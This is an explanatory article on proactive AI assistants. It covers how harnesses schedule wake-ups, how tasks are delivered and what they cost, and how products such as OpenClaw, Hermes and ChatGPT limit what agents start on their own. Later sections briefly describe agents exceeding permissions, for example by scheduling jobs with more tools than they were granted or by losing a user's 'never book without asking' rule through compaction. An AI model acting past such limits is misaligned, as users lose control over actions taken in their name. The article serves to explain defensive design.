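# Unprompted initiative in AI assistants: monitoring, scheduling and choosing how to report

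## What counts as unprompted initiative?

An AI assistant shows unprompted initiative when it acts to serve a user's need without an explicit request. Most assistants built on large language models act only when someone writes to them. Some now also identify matters that will need attention again, arrange to return to them, and choose how to tell the user what they find. Researchers and vendors usually call this "proactivity", a broad term that can cover both a daily news summary the user ordered and an action nobody foresaw.

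In a hypothetical example of unprompted initiative, a user asks an assistant once whether a visa office has new appointment slots. The assistant checks the booking page and answers that there are none. It then schedules an hourly check of the page without being asked, and texts the user when a slot opens two days later.

The assistant made three decisions here. It treated the question as ongoing, because a user who is told "no" still needs a visa. It arranged to check again and chose an interval. It also decided to report by text message, and only when there was news. An assistant can get any one of these wrong while getting the others right. It might recognise the continuing need but only advise the user to ask again tomorrow. Or it might run the checks but post the result in a chat window that the user has closed, so the user misses it and someone else takes the slot.

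How much of this the model decided depends on the software around it. In current usage, an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading their results, until it finishes or stops. A tool is a function outside the model, such as one that fetches a web page, stores a reminder or sends a text message. The model calls it by writing a request in a set format. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its tools alone, as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

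The harness is the software that turns the model into an agent. It supplies the instructions, tools and memory, enforces permissions, carries out the tool calls and starts the model again when a new turn is due. Usage varies a little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that calls the model and handles its tool calls, and calls the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words interchangeably and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together.

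In the visa example, even an excellent model could only have suggested checking again tomorrow if the harness had no scheduling tool. If the harness offered only text messages, the model did not choose the channel. And if the developer's hidden instructions require a follow-up whenever an answer may change, the developer prompted the hourly check, although it looked spontaneous to the user.

### Four degrees of prompting

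Asking whether the user requested an action is therefore too coarse a test, because the user, the developer or the product may have specified more or less of the action beforehand. The same visa check can occur at four degrees of prompting.

A user might order a schedule by writing, "Check the booking page every hour and text me when a slot opens." The need, the interval and the channel all come from the user. The assistant may still have to use judgment, for instance to tell a suitable slot from one for another type of visa, but it isn't taking unprompted initiative.

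A user can give the assistant standing permission to look for useful work by telling it to review open matters from time to time and do what seems helpful. Some products implement this with a heartbeat, a call to the model at fixed intervals. During one of these reviews, the assistant comes across the old visa question and checks the page again. The user asked for the reviews, but the assistant chose to make that particular check.

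The opening example is a case of implied need. No schedule or permission existed, and the question had a yes-or-no answer. But few people ask about visa appointments out of curiosity, so the request suggests a need that will continue after the question is answered. The assistant has to infer that need and judge that the user would rather it run the checks than offer to run them.

Initiative is most clearly unprompted when nothing in the instructions calls for the action. Suppose a user asks the assistant only to file some flight confirmations. The assistant notices that the destination requires a visa, finds no appointment in the calendar, and starts watching the appointment booking page. This could save the trip, but it could also be a nuisance if the user has a second passport and doesn't need a visa.

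Running a task on a schedule the user ordered is not unprompted initiative, and acting on a standing permission is a borderline case. Acting on a need the user only implied does count, as does taking an action that nothing in the conversation called for. A rough way to distinguish these last two is to ask whether the user, on learning of the action, would say "that is what I meant" or "I had not thought of that". This takes interpretation, and careful readers of the same conversation will sometimes disagree.

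Most products sold as "proactive" rely on schedules the user has requested and on standing permissions. This is probably because a model does nothing between calls, so someone has to arrange in advance for it to run, and the simplest way is a schedule or trigger that the user switches on. Switching it on also establishes the user's consent beforehand.

The clearest evidence comes from coding agents. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, compared five deployed ones using public documentation and press reports. They sorted them into three levels:

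- Reactive agents run only when a developer prompts them.
- Scheduled agents run at set times or on preset events.
- Situation-aware agents watch a continuous stream of events, weigh the benefit of speaking against the cost of interrupting, and adjust to the developer's responses.

Bui and Evangelopoulos classified four of the five products as scheduled (GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, Google's Jules, Cursor Automations and Claude Code Routines) and the fifth, Cursor Background Agents, as reactive. The only entry at the situation-aware level was a reference architecture with no deployed product. The researchers found no documentation that any of the five meaningfully calculated interruption cost or treated silence as a deliberate choice.

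Both researchers work at Google Labs, which has an obvious interest in the field, and they did not test how the agents behave. Their comparison also does not settle what counts as unprompted initiative in general assistants. They note that some of these assistants already adapt to feedback or to whether the user is present.

### A definition and five design dimensions

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour intended to fill gaps in a user's needs, opportunities or problems "without an explicit request". An hourly check that the user requested does not meet this definition, however useful it is. Nor does asking which type of visa the user means, because Oh and colleagues treat clarifying ambiguous requests as a separate field of research. Bui and Evangelopoulos take a broader view and count a well-timed question as one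 of a proactive agent's four possible actions, along with notifying, drafting and staying silent.

The definition does not require the help to be welcome. An assistant that pesters a user about a visa meets it as fully as one that saves the trip. Oh and colleagues therefore treat usefulness as a separate question, which they judge by benefits, costs and uncertainty.

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the problem so that an agent can succeed by proposing nothing. At time *t* the agent takes in events in the environment, the user's activities and the state of the environment, and outputs a prediction *P*, which is either a proposed task or nothing. The score *R* is 1 if the agent proposes a task and the user accepts it, or if the agent proposes nothing and the user needs no help. Otherwise *R* is 0. An assistant that doesn't follow up on the visa question, because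 the user was only asking for a curious friend, therefore scores the same as one that proposes a check the user accepts.

Oh and colleagues set out five design dimensions along which proactive agents differ. The table applies each to the visa example.

| Dimension | What it settles | Values | In the visa example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task scope | Whether the help belongs to the user's current task | Within-task; out-of-task | Within-task: the user asked about slots |
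| Anticipation horizon | When the user will need the help | Immediate; within-interaction (later in the current active period); out-of-interaction (after it) | Out-of-interaction: the slot opens two days later |
| Activation trigger | What prompts the search for useful work | User-triggered (an ongoing request); event-triggered; agent-triggered (the agent's own review) | User-triggered at first; the later checks follow the agent's own schedule |
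| Processing timing | When the work runs | Interaction time; sleep time | Both: an hourly check runs whether or not the user is active |
| Intervention depth | How far the agent goes alone | Prepare; suggest; execute | Mixed: the checks run without confirmation, but the user books the slot |

"Sleep time" means any inactive period between active phases of the user's work, including actual sleep. On the scale of intervention depth, an agent can prepare, by gathering material without presenting it; suggest, by presenting its work for the user to review; or execute, by acting without further confirmation. If the visa assistant had booked the slot itself, it would have fully executed the step that matters most to the user.

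The dimensions can vary independently. In one example from Oh and colleagues, a user is debugging code when a calendar notification announces a research meeting in ten minutes, and the agent fetches the notes from the previous meeting and suggests a recap. An event triggers this help, which falls outside the user's current task. In another example, an agent asked to fix a parsing error finds a separate defect in the same pipeline and fixes that too. The second fix falls within the task, and the agent makes it on its own, though another user might have preferred a suggestion.

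None of the five dimensions covers the delivery channel, which is how a result reaches the user. A designer could settle all five for the visa assistant and still not know whether it should text, email or call the user.

Oh and colleagues wrote a shopping scenario for their test environment that is similar to the visa case. On a Monday evening, a simulated user called Jordan asks whether a certain monitor really costs £150. A good agent should answer and work out that Jordan also needs a £10 cable to connect the monitor to a laptop. If Jordan still wants the monitor, the agent should schedule its own stock check for the next morning, even though Jordan has not asked it to follow up.

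What the agent may do after recognising the need depends on which of three versions of Jordan it is serving. The first requires approval before the agent even saves a purchase plan to the connected collection. The second lets it save the plan but not buy, and the third lets it place the £160 order. The need is the same in all three cases, so recognising a need does not give an agent permission to act on it.

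### Initiative, autonomy and capability

Researchers distinguished starting work unprompted from working unsupervised long before language models. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) listed four properties of a software agent: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. Autonomy meant operating without direct human intervention, and pro-activeness meant goal-directed behaviour "by taking the initiative". In one of the paper's opening scenes, set in an imagined future, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper. It begins "without prompting" to look into travel and presents a summary of the cheapest and most convenient options, but doesn't book any.

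Four years later, Horvitz asked in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* when such initiative is worth taking. "Mixed-initiative" means that person and software can each start a step of shared work. His test system, LookOut, read the email that a user had open in Microsoft Outlook and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. Depending on the expected benefits and drawbacks, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and filled in the calendar entry. Horvitz listed poor guesses about users' goals and poor timing among the key problems with such software. The recent papers on proactive agents still start from his account.

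Initiative concerns who starts the work, autonomy how long it runs unsupervised, and capability how well the agent can do it. A coding agent that spends six hours on a job its user assigned shows much autonomy but perhaps no initiative. If the visa assistant only asked, "Shall I keep checking?" and waited for a reply, it would show initiative but little autonomy.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe an agent of this second sort. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and grade it by whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the lowest level, where the user is the operator, the agent may volunteer search queries when the user opens a browser, but it carries out none of its own proposals without approval.

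On the same account, autonomy is a choice that developers make, separate from capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, whereas an agent with only a calculator has a lot if it runs unsupervised in the background. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this distinction into a procedure for organisations, with one rating for what an agent can do and another for the autonomy it may have. The capability rating informs the autonomy rating but doesn't determine it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, most evaluations of agent autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

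Initiative does not simply follow from capability. Oh and colleagues argue that proactive help does not require a better model, since the same model can do more for a user if it also works when the user is not using it. But a model that cannot tell a passing question from a continuing need will not act well on the difference, whatever its harness allows.

It is easy to mistake autonomy for initiative in usage data. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code, its coding agent, works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing capability was not the only cause. These figures measure how long the agent ran, regardless of who started the work.

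In the same study, Claude rated nearly a million individual tool calls for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10. A group of routine system-health checks, run during heartbeats, averaged 8.0, one of the higher scores. Nobody was at the keyboard when these checks ran, but someone had set up the heartbeat, and quite possibly the list of things to check.

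## How can a model that only answers when called act later on its own?

A language model does nothing between calls, and it keeps from one call to the next only what the harness saves and sends back. If the visa assistant writes "I'll check again in an hour" but the harness stores nothing, the check won't happen.

Any later action therefore needs a wake-up, which is a call that starts a new turn without a new message from the user. It also needs stored text from which the model can work out what the earlier turn intended. For the visa check, the sequence is:

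1. During the first conversation, the model calls a scheduling tool and supplies an instruction and a time.
2. The harness saves both.
3. A scheduler, an ordinary program with access to a clock, waits for the saved time.
4. When the time comes, the harness puts the saved instruction into a new prompt and calls the model.
5. The model loads the booking page with a tool, reads the result and writes a reply.
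6. The harness delivers the reply to the user or discards it.

The model takes part only in the first and fifth steps. Conventional software does the rest.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people connect to their messaging apps, email and calendars, has a scheduler in a long-running program called the Gateway. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, scheduled jobs run "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model". The Gateway keeps them in a database, so they survive a restart, but none can start while the Gateway is off. If it runs on a laptop that the user shuts down at night, a job that checks for visa slots won't run until morning.

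### Four kinds of wake-up

A heartbeat calls the model at a fixed interval with a general instruction, such as to go through a checklist and report anything urgent. The harness sets when the call happens, and the model judges whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw uses heartbeats for checks that don't need exact timing, such as the inbox, calendar and notifications, and covers several in one turn. It uses scheduled tasks for precise times and one-off reminders.

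A scheduled task has its own instruction and timing. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists three time-based forms: a single run at a set time, a fixed interval, and a cron expression. Cron is an old Unix scheduling program whose compact notation for repeating times is still widely used. For example, `0 7 * * 1-5` means 7 a.m. every weekday.

An external event can also start a turn. OpenClaw can wait for a command to finish, or watch the lines that a long-running program prints and call the model when one matches a pattern. Many outside services, probably including a visa office's website, send no signal when something changes, so the harness has to check for changes itself. The user or agent attaches a short script to a schedule, and the script reads the current status, compares it with the one saved from the last check, and calls the model only if the condition holds. OpenClaw allows such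 checks as often as every 30 seconds and limits each one to 30 seconds and five tool calls.

Finally, the model can schedule its own next run. A recurring OpenClaw job can have a minimum and a maximum gap between runs, say 15 minutes and four hours. During a run, the model can use the `next_check` tool action to propose a delay, which starts when the run ends successfully. If the model proposes a day, OpenClaw silently shortens the delay to four hours. If the run fails, OpenClaw discards the proposal and applies its ordinary retry rules.

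This last kind gives the model the most control over timing, but only within a job that already exists. With OpenClaw's `/loop` command, for example, the owner can set a fixed interval or leave it out and let the model choose how long to wait before each run, from one minute to one hour.

### OpenClaw's heartbeat, before and after its redesign

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the design in use in mid-2026. By default, the harness sent the model a fixed prompt, called a heartbeat, every 30 minutes, or every hour under some Anthropic login methods. The prompt was formatted as a user message and told the model to read HEARTBEAT.md if the file existed, follow it strictly, and answer HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needed attention. The file held a short checklist, with items such as a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. Users could write it themselves or ask the agent to.

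The default prompt also contained "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats." An agent that obeyed this would not return to last Monday's visa question unless someone had added it to the checklist. Yet the same page describes the default prompt as "intentionally broad" and quotes looser wording that does not appear in the default prompt it prints, including "Checkup sometimes on your human during day time". An agent running on the looser wording might send its user "anything you need?" one afternoon because it was instructed to check in.

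Code then decided what to do with the reply. If the reply began or ended with HEARTBEAT_OK and the remaining text was 300 characters or fewer, the harness dropped the whole message. A reply such as "A visa slot has opened on Tuesday. HEARTBEAT_OK" would never have reached the user, so the model had to leave the marker out of any real alert. Heartbeats also had no outside delivery target by default, so even a correctly written alert stayed inside OpenClaw unless the user changed that setting.

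If the checklist file existed but held nothing of substance, the harness skipped the call to save money. If there was no file, the harness called the model anyway and left it to decide what to do, which gave it more room for initiative than any other heartbeat setting.

OpenClaw has since replaced the separate heartbeat system. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that first-time setup now creates one ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". The job still runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies a different interval. It waits until the agent is idle, uses the agent's main conversation and sends its results to the owner as a direct message. If the owner deletes the job, the next restart does not recreate it.

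The new version no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when a check runs. An upgrade tool copies the old checklist into a "scratch", a private note attached to the job, which the agent can read and update during a run. The agent now replies NO_REPLY to stay silent.

The redesign also removed a filter that had suppressed duplicate heartbeat messages. If a visa slot stays open for three hours and the agent checks every hour, the user could now receive three alerts about it, unless the model notes in the scratch that it has already reported the slot.

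### The tool call behind the visa check

A heartbeat can rely on a general checklist, but the instructions for a scheduled task must include its full purpose. For the visa example, the model might write the call below. The field names are illustrative, since each harness has its own. The check runs only in the daytime so that no text arrives at night.

```json
{
  "tool": "schedule_task",
  "instruction": "Load the visa office's booking page at <address>. Look for tourist-visa appointments for one adult before 30 November 2026. If there is one, report its date, time and booking link. If there is none, reply NO_REPLY. Do not book.",
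  "recurrence": "0 7-22 * * *",
  "time_zone": "America/New_York",
  "stop_condition": "after the first reported slot, or on 30 November 2026",
  "delivery": { "channel": "sms", "to": "<the user's number>" }
}
```

The instruction for a scheduled job has to make sense to a model that has seen nothing else. OpenClaw's *Automations (cron)* describes "isolated" jobs, which start each run with a fresh transcript. Nous Research, which makes the open-source agent Hermes, warns users in *Automate Anything with Cron* that scheduled jobs have no memory of the current chat, so their prompts must be completely self-contained. If the instruction were only "check again", the model wouldn't know which page to load or what to look for.

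Without a recurrence rule, the check runs only once. The assistant looks an hour later, finds nothing and misses the slot that opens two days later. A recurrence rule can also be wrong. OpenClaw warns that a cron rule meant to fire at nine o'clock on the 15th of the month only if it is a Monday may instead fire on every 15th and every Monday.

If a scheduled job doesn't specify a time zone, OpenClaw interprets its cron expression in the time zone of the machine that runs the Gateway. If that machine is a server set to Coordinated Universal Time and the user is in New York in October, the checks run from 3 a.m. to 6 p.m. New York time. The first text might wake the user, and the assistant won't look for slots in the evening.

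Without a stop condition, the assistant keeps checking after the user has the visa. Each run costs money, and each new slot produces another unwanted text. Two OpenClaw features could help. A job with a condition script can switch itself off after the first successful run that the script triggers. An agent working on a trusted scheduled job may also remove a job that is no longer needed, but it has to notice this first.

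The least obvious failures involve where the result is delivered. When a job comes from a conversation and has no outside route, OpenClaw returns the result to that conversation, which the user may have closed. Another setting, "last", sends the result to whichever channel the agent used last. If that was a group chat, a message about the user's visa might go to their football team. OpenClaw has added an "owner" target that sends results only to a direct-message address it has positively identified as the owner's.

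Either the user or the agent can create such a job. When a user repeatedly asks for much the same thing, OpenClaw's agent offers to schedule it. The model itself recognises the pattern in the conversation, without a separate program to detect repetition, and checks the existing jobs for a duplicate. It then states the proposed task and schedule in plain words, for example that it will summarise overnight updates every weekday at seven. If the user agrees, the agent creates the job and runs it once straight away as a visible test. If the test fails, the agent removes the job and tells the user.

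OpenClaw's developers prompt the model to offer a schedule even though the user hasn't asked for one. The harness includes this prompting only for agents that have the scheduling tool. The model still has to recognize that three differently worded requests are for the same job.

### Returning to the conversation or starting afresh

Harness designers also have to choose how much of the earlier conversation to give the model when it is called again. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a Hermes feature that calls the model within the current conversation, with the full discussion available, once a set interval has passed and the session is idle. Each session can have only one heartbeat. Hermes also supports an unlimited number of scheduled jobs, which start a fresh session each time they run.

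Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, makes a similar distinction. OpenAI's *Automations* describes "thread automations", which return to the same conversation at intervals of minutes, days or weeks, and standalone automations, which start from a new prompt. OpenClaw adds a middle option, in which a job runs separately but reads a limited part of the conversation as it stood when someone created the job.

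Suppose the visa user writes on Tuesday, "Never mind, I got an appointment by phone." If the model wakes up in the same conversation, it sees that message and can tell that the check is pointless. In a fresh session, it sees only Monday's instruction and checks anyway. But a fresh session costs far less per run and contains no old, irrelevant material to distract the model.

### Jobs that need no model

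Much scheduled work requires no judgment when it runs. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source agent framework from a research group at the appliance maker Midea. The framework has four modes for scheduled tasks: pure notification, pure script, pure agent, and a hybrid of script and agent. These modes are meant to keep the number of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge, in proportion to the reasoning a task needs.

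The visa case has an example of each mode. A reminder to bring a passport to the appointment is a notification, because the text is known in advance and only has to arrive on time. Saving a copy of the booking page every hour needs a script. A weekly summary of changes to the entry rules needs an agent, because the model must find, read and compare documents. The slot check suits the hybrid mode. A script loads the page and compares it with the previous version, and the model runs only when something has changed, to judge whether the new slot fits the user's plans.

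Other harnesses use much the same arrangement. In Hermes, a script can run before each scheduled job and pass its output to the model. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* describes jobs that never call a model, and a user can switch an existing job between the two types. OpenClaw also runs commands and scripts on a schedule without a model turn, and can send their output through the same routes as an agent's reply.

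Scripts save money but can fail without anyone noticing. If the visa office redesigns its page, a script that searches for a particular label may miss open slots for months. A model reading the page would be more likely to notice the new layout. OpenClaw advises authors to report failed checks as well as successful ones, because a watcher that goes quiet when its check fails "looks healthy while broken".

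These jobs also make it harder to judge whether a model showed initiative. A text message announcing a slot looks the same whether a model decided to send it a moment earlier or a ten-line script detected a changed word. In the second case, no model was running when the message was sent, so any initiative lay in the earlier decision to set up the script, which may have been the user's.

### What a heartbeat costs

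The default interval of 30 minutes gives 48 heartbeats a day. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens if it sends the full conversation history, and about 2,000 to 5,000 if it runs in a fresh session. Prices vary widely between models and change often, so the table assumes a round $5 per million input tokens.

| | Full history | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per heartbeat | 100,000 | 2,000–5,000 |
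| Tokens per day (× 48) | 4.8 million | 96,000–240,000 |
| Cost per day | $24 | $0.48–$1.20 |
| Cost per 30 days | $720 | $14.40–$36 |

The cost is proportional to the model's price, so a model at a tenth of the assumed price would cost $72 a month with full history. At either price, the full history costs 20 to 50 times as much as a fresh session.

These figures are rough. They leave out the text the model writes, which providers usually charge for at a higher rate. They also treat each heartbeat as a single call, although an agent that uses three tools in sequence may send its context to the model four times. Caching can lower the cost, since many providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt they have processed recently.

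A user can reduce the bill by choosing a cheaper model or by limiting the heartbeat to certain hours. Running it only between 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. reduces the number of heartbeats from 48 to 26 a day, which cuts the cost by 46 per cent. A script that decides whether to call the model saves far more. It can check a page every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, without using any tokens until it finds something.

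Cost therefore affects how much initiative an assistant can show. With full history, the model can connect a new email with a remark from last week, but at these prices few people would pay for that 48 times a day. The cheap version gives the model little more than a checklist. A later section covers the related problem of how an agent should space its checks during a single long task.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

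Code and model share the decisions in every one of these designs. The table shows how current versions of OpenClaw divide them.

| Decision | What code or stored settings fix | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| When to run | The schedule, the permitted hours, and the shortest and longest gap | The next check within those bounds, if the job allows it |
| Whether to call the model | Skips the call if the checklist is empty or a condition script finds nothing | Nothing |
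| Whether to stay silent | Suppresses a reply that consists of the silence marker | Whether the findings deserve a message |
| Where to report | The delivery route stored with the job | Whether to send a message directly as well, where a chat route exists |
| Which tools to use | The list of permitted tools | Which of them to call, and in what order |

When the model judges that nothing is worth reporting, it replies with a silence marker, and code withholds that reply from the user. In Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*, the marker works only if it is the entire reply, so a reply that merely mentions it still reaches the user. Hermes records the silent turn and still shows failed turns as errors.

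A model usually follows a limit written in its prompt, but a limit in code makes the action impossible, or at least stops it at the point where the code runs. Nous Research used code to prevent runaway scheduling in Hermes, which switches off its scheduling tools during scheduled runs so that one job cannot create another. If every hourly job created one more hourly job each time it ran, a single job would grow to 1,024 within ten hours.

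An instruction such as "do not create new jobs" would prevent this most of the time. But small failure rates add up when a model runs all day. If the model fails to follow the instruction in 1 per cent of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a day of 48 heartbeats is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38 per cent.

A prompt also works only while it is part of the model's input. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary may drop a constraint the user stated early on. Nothing signals the error, later reasoning builds on it, and it can't be corrected once the original text is gone. If the visa user said "never book without asking me" on Monday, the agent on Thursday may be working from a summary that omits this.

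Zhu and colleagues therefore place important limits in the harness. One method is a hook, a piece of code that runs at a certain point, such as just before every tool call. A hook can block the deletion of files in a protected folder whether or not the model has been given the rule. Their framework also requires the user's explicit permission before high-risk actions.

OpenClaw applies the same principle to the jobs that agents create. These jobs can use only the tools that were available in the turn that created them, and the agent cannot add tools later. Without this rule, an agent with few permissions in a conversation could schedule a job that runs with more.

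Code limits have weaknesses too. They can enforce only what a programmer can specify exactly, such as "send no texts after 10 p.m." An instruction like "don't bother me about slots I couldn't use" requires judgment about the user's life. A code limit may also interfere with useful work. If a scheduled OpenClaw run needs approval for a command, it waits for the user's decision, and someone else may take the visa slot in the meantime.

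A code limit may also cover less than its name suggests. OpenClaw's `--no-deliver` option turns off automatic delivery of a job's result. According to OpenClaw, the agent can still use its own messaging tool when a chat route is available. A user who set the option and expected silence could therefore still receive a message if the model calls that tool.

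## What may today's assistants start without a request?

In a consumer product such as ChatGPT, the company decides how often the assistant may run, which channels it can use and when it has to ask permission. People who run OpenClaw or Hermes can change most of these settings themselves. By late 2026, OpenAI and xAI let their assistants read, research and prepare work while the user was away, but put checks on actions that spend money or affect other people. OpenAI had also begun to let an agent choose how to contact its user. New recurring tasks in ChatGPT still usually began with a request.

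### ChatGPT's scheduled tasks

OpenAI launched scheduled tasks in January 2025 as a beta for ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT could run a stored prompt at a set time, once or repeatedly, even if the user was offline. Typical uses were reminders, daily briefings and language practice. The user chose the work and the time, so these tasks involved little or no unprompted initiative.

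Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, gave the model more freedom. Once a day, the model picked subjects based on the user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, researched them, and presented the results in the morning as cards. Pulse was a clear case of standing permission because the user had agreed to a daily report without saying what should be in it.

Pulse lasted less than a year. According to a chronology in AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Tasks* (2026), it ended on 17 June 2026, the same day OpenAI released a redesigned version of scheduled tasks. SQ Magazine quoted OpenAI as saying it was bringing "those learnings", apparently from Pulse, back into scheduled tasks for "a more focused experience". In practice, users went back to choosing the subjects themselves.

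The redesign added monitoring tasks, which search the web and connected apps. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*, they send an alert only when something has changed. OpenAI explains in its help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* that a monitoring task can use what it found in earlier runs and stop once it meets a defined end condition. In the visa check, these features would let the assistant avoid reporting the same slot twice and stop looking after 30 November.

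In an example from OpenAI, a user writes, "Let me know when my package is delivered." ChatGPT replies that it will check Gmail every hour for news of delivered packages, and names the task Package Delivery Watch. The user didn't mention Gmail or an hourly check. ChatGPT chose both, so the model can exercise some judgment even in a task the user requested.

OpenAI's instructions for creating a task start with a user asking ChatGPT to do something. "Let me know when a visa slot opens" would be such a request, but the user in the opening example asked only whether there were any slots.

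OpenAI also limits how many tasks a user can have active at once. The limit is three on the Free and Go plans, five on Plus, ten on Business and Edu, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. On eligible paid plans, a task can run up to once an hour at an exact time. On the Free plan, a recurring task can run at most once a day, within a broad window such as the morning. A Plus subscriber with five hourly tasks could have 120 runs a day, while a Free user could have three.

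These limits matter for anything that changes quickly. If a visa slot opens at 9.05 and someone takes it at 9.40, a check on the hour will miss it. A user on the Free plan could miss every slot for weeks. OpenClaw's far more frequent script checks would probably catch the 9.05 slot, but the owner has to keep the software running.

Each ChatGPT run can count towards the user's plan allowance even if it produces no message, because the model still does the work. OpenAI suggests pausing tasks that are no longer useful or running them less often.

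OpenAI may also pause a task automatically if it becomes inactive, which SQ Magazine describes as users not interacting with a recurring task for an extended period. This stops forgotten tasks from running forever, but it could also pause monitoring that the user still wants. A visa check that finds no slots for six weeks should send nothing for six weeks, which leaves the user with no message to respond to. OpenAI's help page gives no time limit for inactivity. The user may have to open the Scheduled page to find out whether the assistant has found no slots or has stopped looking.

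### Tasks that respond to events

AI Toolbox reports that on 25 August 2026 OpenAI added tasks that respond to activity in Gmail, Slack and GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. These tasks run in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that handles longer jobs with documents, apps and a browser. For example, a Gmail task can start when a message arrives from a particular sender, and a GitHub task can start when someone proposes a change to the code.

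To create an event-triggered task, the user describes the event and the action, then reviews the trigger, condition and prompt that ChatGPT prepares. Connecting an app does not create a task. For Slack, the user must also add ChatGPT to every channel it should monitor. These steps make it hard to set up a task by accident.

Once a task exists, events can trigger the model far more often than a schedule can. OpenAI allows up to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day across all of a user's event-triggered tasks, and may group several events together. If the visa office sends an email whenever a slot opens, an event-triggered task could respond without waiting for the next hourly check, but the user still needs a monitoring task if the office only updates its website.

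### Features that start without a request

OpenAI documents one scheduled task that users may receive without creating it. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT Finances may add a task called "Weekly finances update". Existing Finances users may get a one-time notification when OpenAI adds the task. Users can pause or delete it.

Connecting the account triggers the task, so OpenAI decided when designing the product that users need regular updates and should get them weekly. To the user, it may look as if the assistant noticed that money needs regular attention, but the model decides at most what to put in each update. The user's consent is also weaker than for an ordinary scheduled task, because someone who connects a bank account to ask one question has not necessarily agreed to a weekly message.

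Another feature makes unprompted suggestions. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing "composer predictions" in Codex. After Codex answers, a suggested next message may appear in the user's text box. Pressing Tab accepts the suggestion but does not send it. The feature is on by default for the Pro users in the test, who can turn it off. On the scale of intervention depth used by Oh and colleagues, it goes no further than suggesting.

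OpenAI also says that GPT-6 can begin an answer, continue thinking or using tools, and then add findings "without another prompt". These additions are still part of an answer the user requested, whereas the visa assistant has to start a new turn hours after the conversation ends.

### Dots: a goal in place of a schedule

OpenAI again introduced standing permissions on 29 September 2026 with dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). A user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. The dot then works between conversations on its own cloud computer, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, and can return the results for review.

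A scheduled task needs an instruction and a time, but a user can give a dot a goal, such as "help me get to the conference in December", and specify less of the work in advance. The dot could presumably work out that the trip requires a visa, find the booking page and return to it later. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear how much of the timing the model chooses and how much the surrounding software sets.

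Dots can also look for useful work when they have no assigned task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that they do this "proactive research" through read-only connections. A dot can look through a connected account, but it needs permission to send messages from the account or change anything in it.

A read-only connection does not limit how much the dot reads or how often it interrupts its user. An agent could read every email in an inbox, correctly conclude that nothing is urgent, and still have seen far more than the user expected. It could also report ten harmless discoveries in a day. The restriction protects the user's accounts and the people the user deals with, but the user still needs a way to say what is worth reporting.

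Digital Trends repeats three examples from OpenAI's announcement. A dot can look into a software bug after a colleague mentions it in Slack, build an app from a completed design, or notice an invoice that the user never sent and prepare it for the user's approval. The invoice is the best example of an unstated need, because the user may have forgotten it. Building an app goes further than preparing an invoice for approval, but it may affect nobody else until someone publishes the app.

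Users set the limits through ChatGPT's app controls. Custom Rules specify which actions the dot can take alone, which need approval and which it can never take. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* also describes broader permission levels, such as "Allow read", "Allow low-risk" and "Allow all". OpenAI may require extra review for an action that affects another service, exposes sensitive information or would be hard to undo. Examples include sending an email, deleting a file, changing security settings and buying something. ChatGPT may also refuse a request instead of asking the user to approve it.

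Custom Rules seem able to satisfy two versions of Oh and colleagues' simulated shopper, Jordan: the two who don't let the agent buy anything. But a dot could not complete a ChatGPT Wallet purchase on its own for the Jordan who lets the agent place the order. According to OpenAI's *Release notes*, the user must review the seller, items, total and card, then authorise the payment with a biometric check such as Face ID.

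### A dot chooses its channel

At launch, users could reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. On 28 October, OpenAI began adding texting through iMessage on iPhones and RCS, a newer replacement for SMS, on Android phones. Texting started as a beta for Pro users in the United States. The dot keeps the same memory across ChatGPT and text messages, so a user can assign a job in one and ask about it in the other.

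Diario TI's *Los dots de ChatGPT ya pueden escribir por iMessage y RCS*, citing OpenAI's documentation, says that a dot uses the context of its conversations and connected channels to choose among these ways of notifying the user. The user can set rules for this choice, such as asking for a text only when something needs attention and leaving routine updates in ChatGPT.

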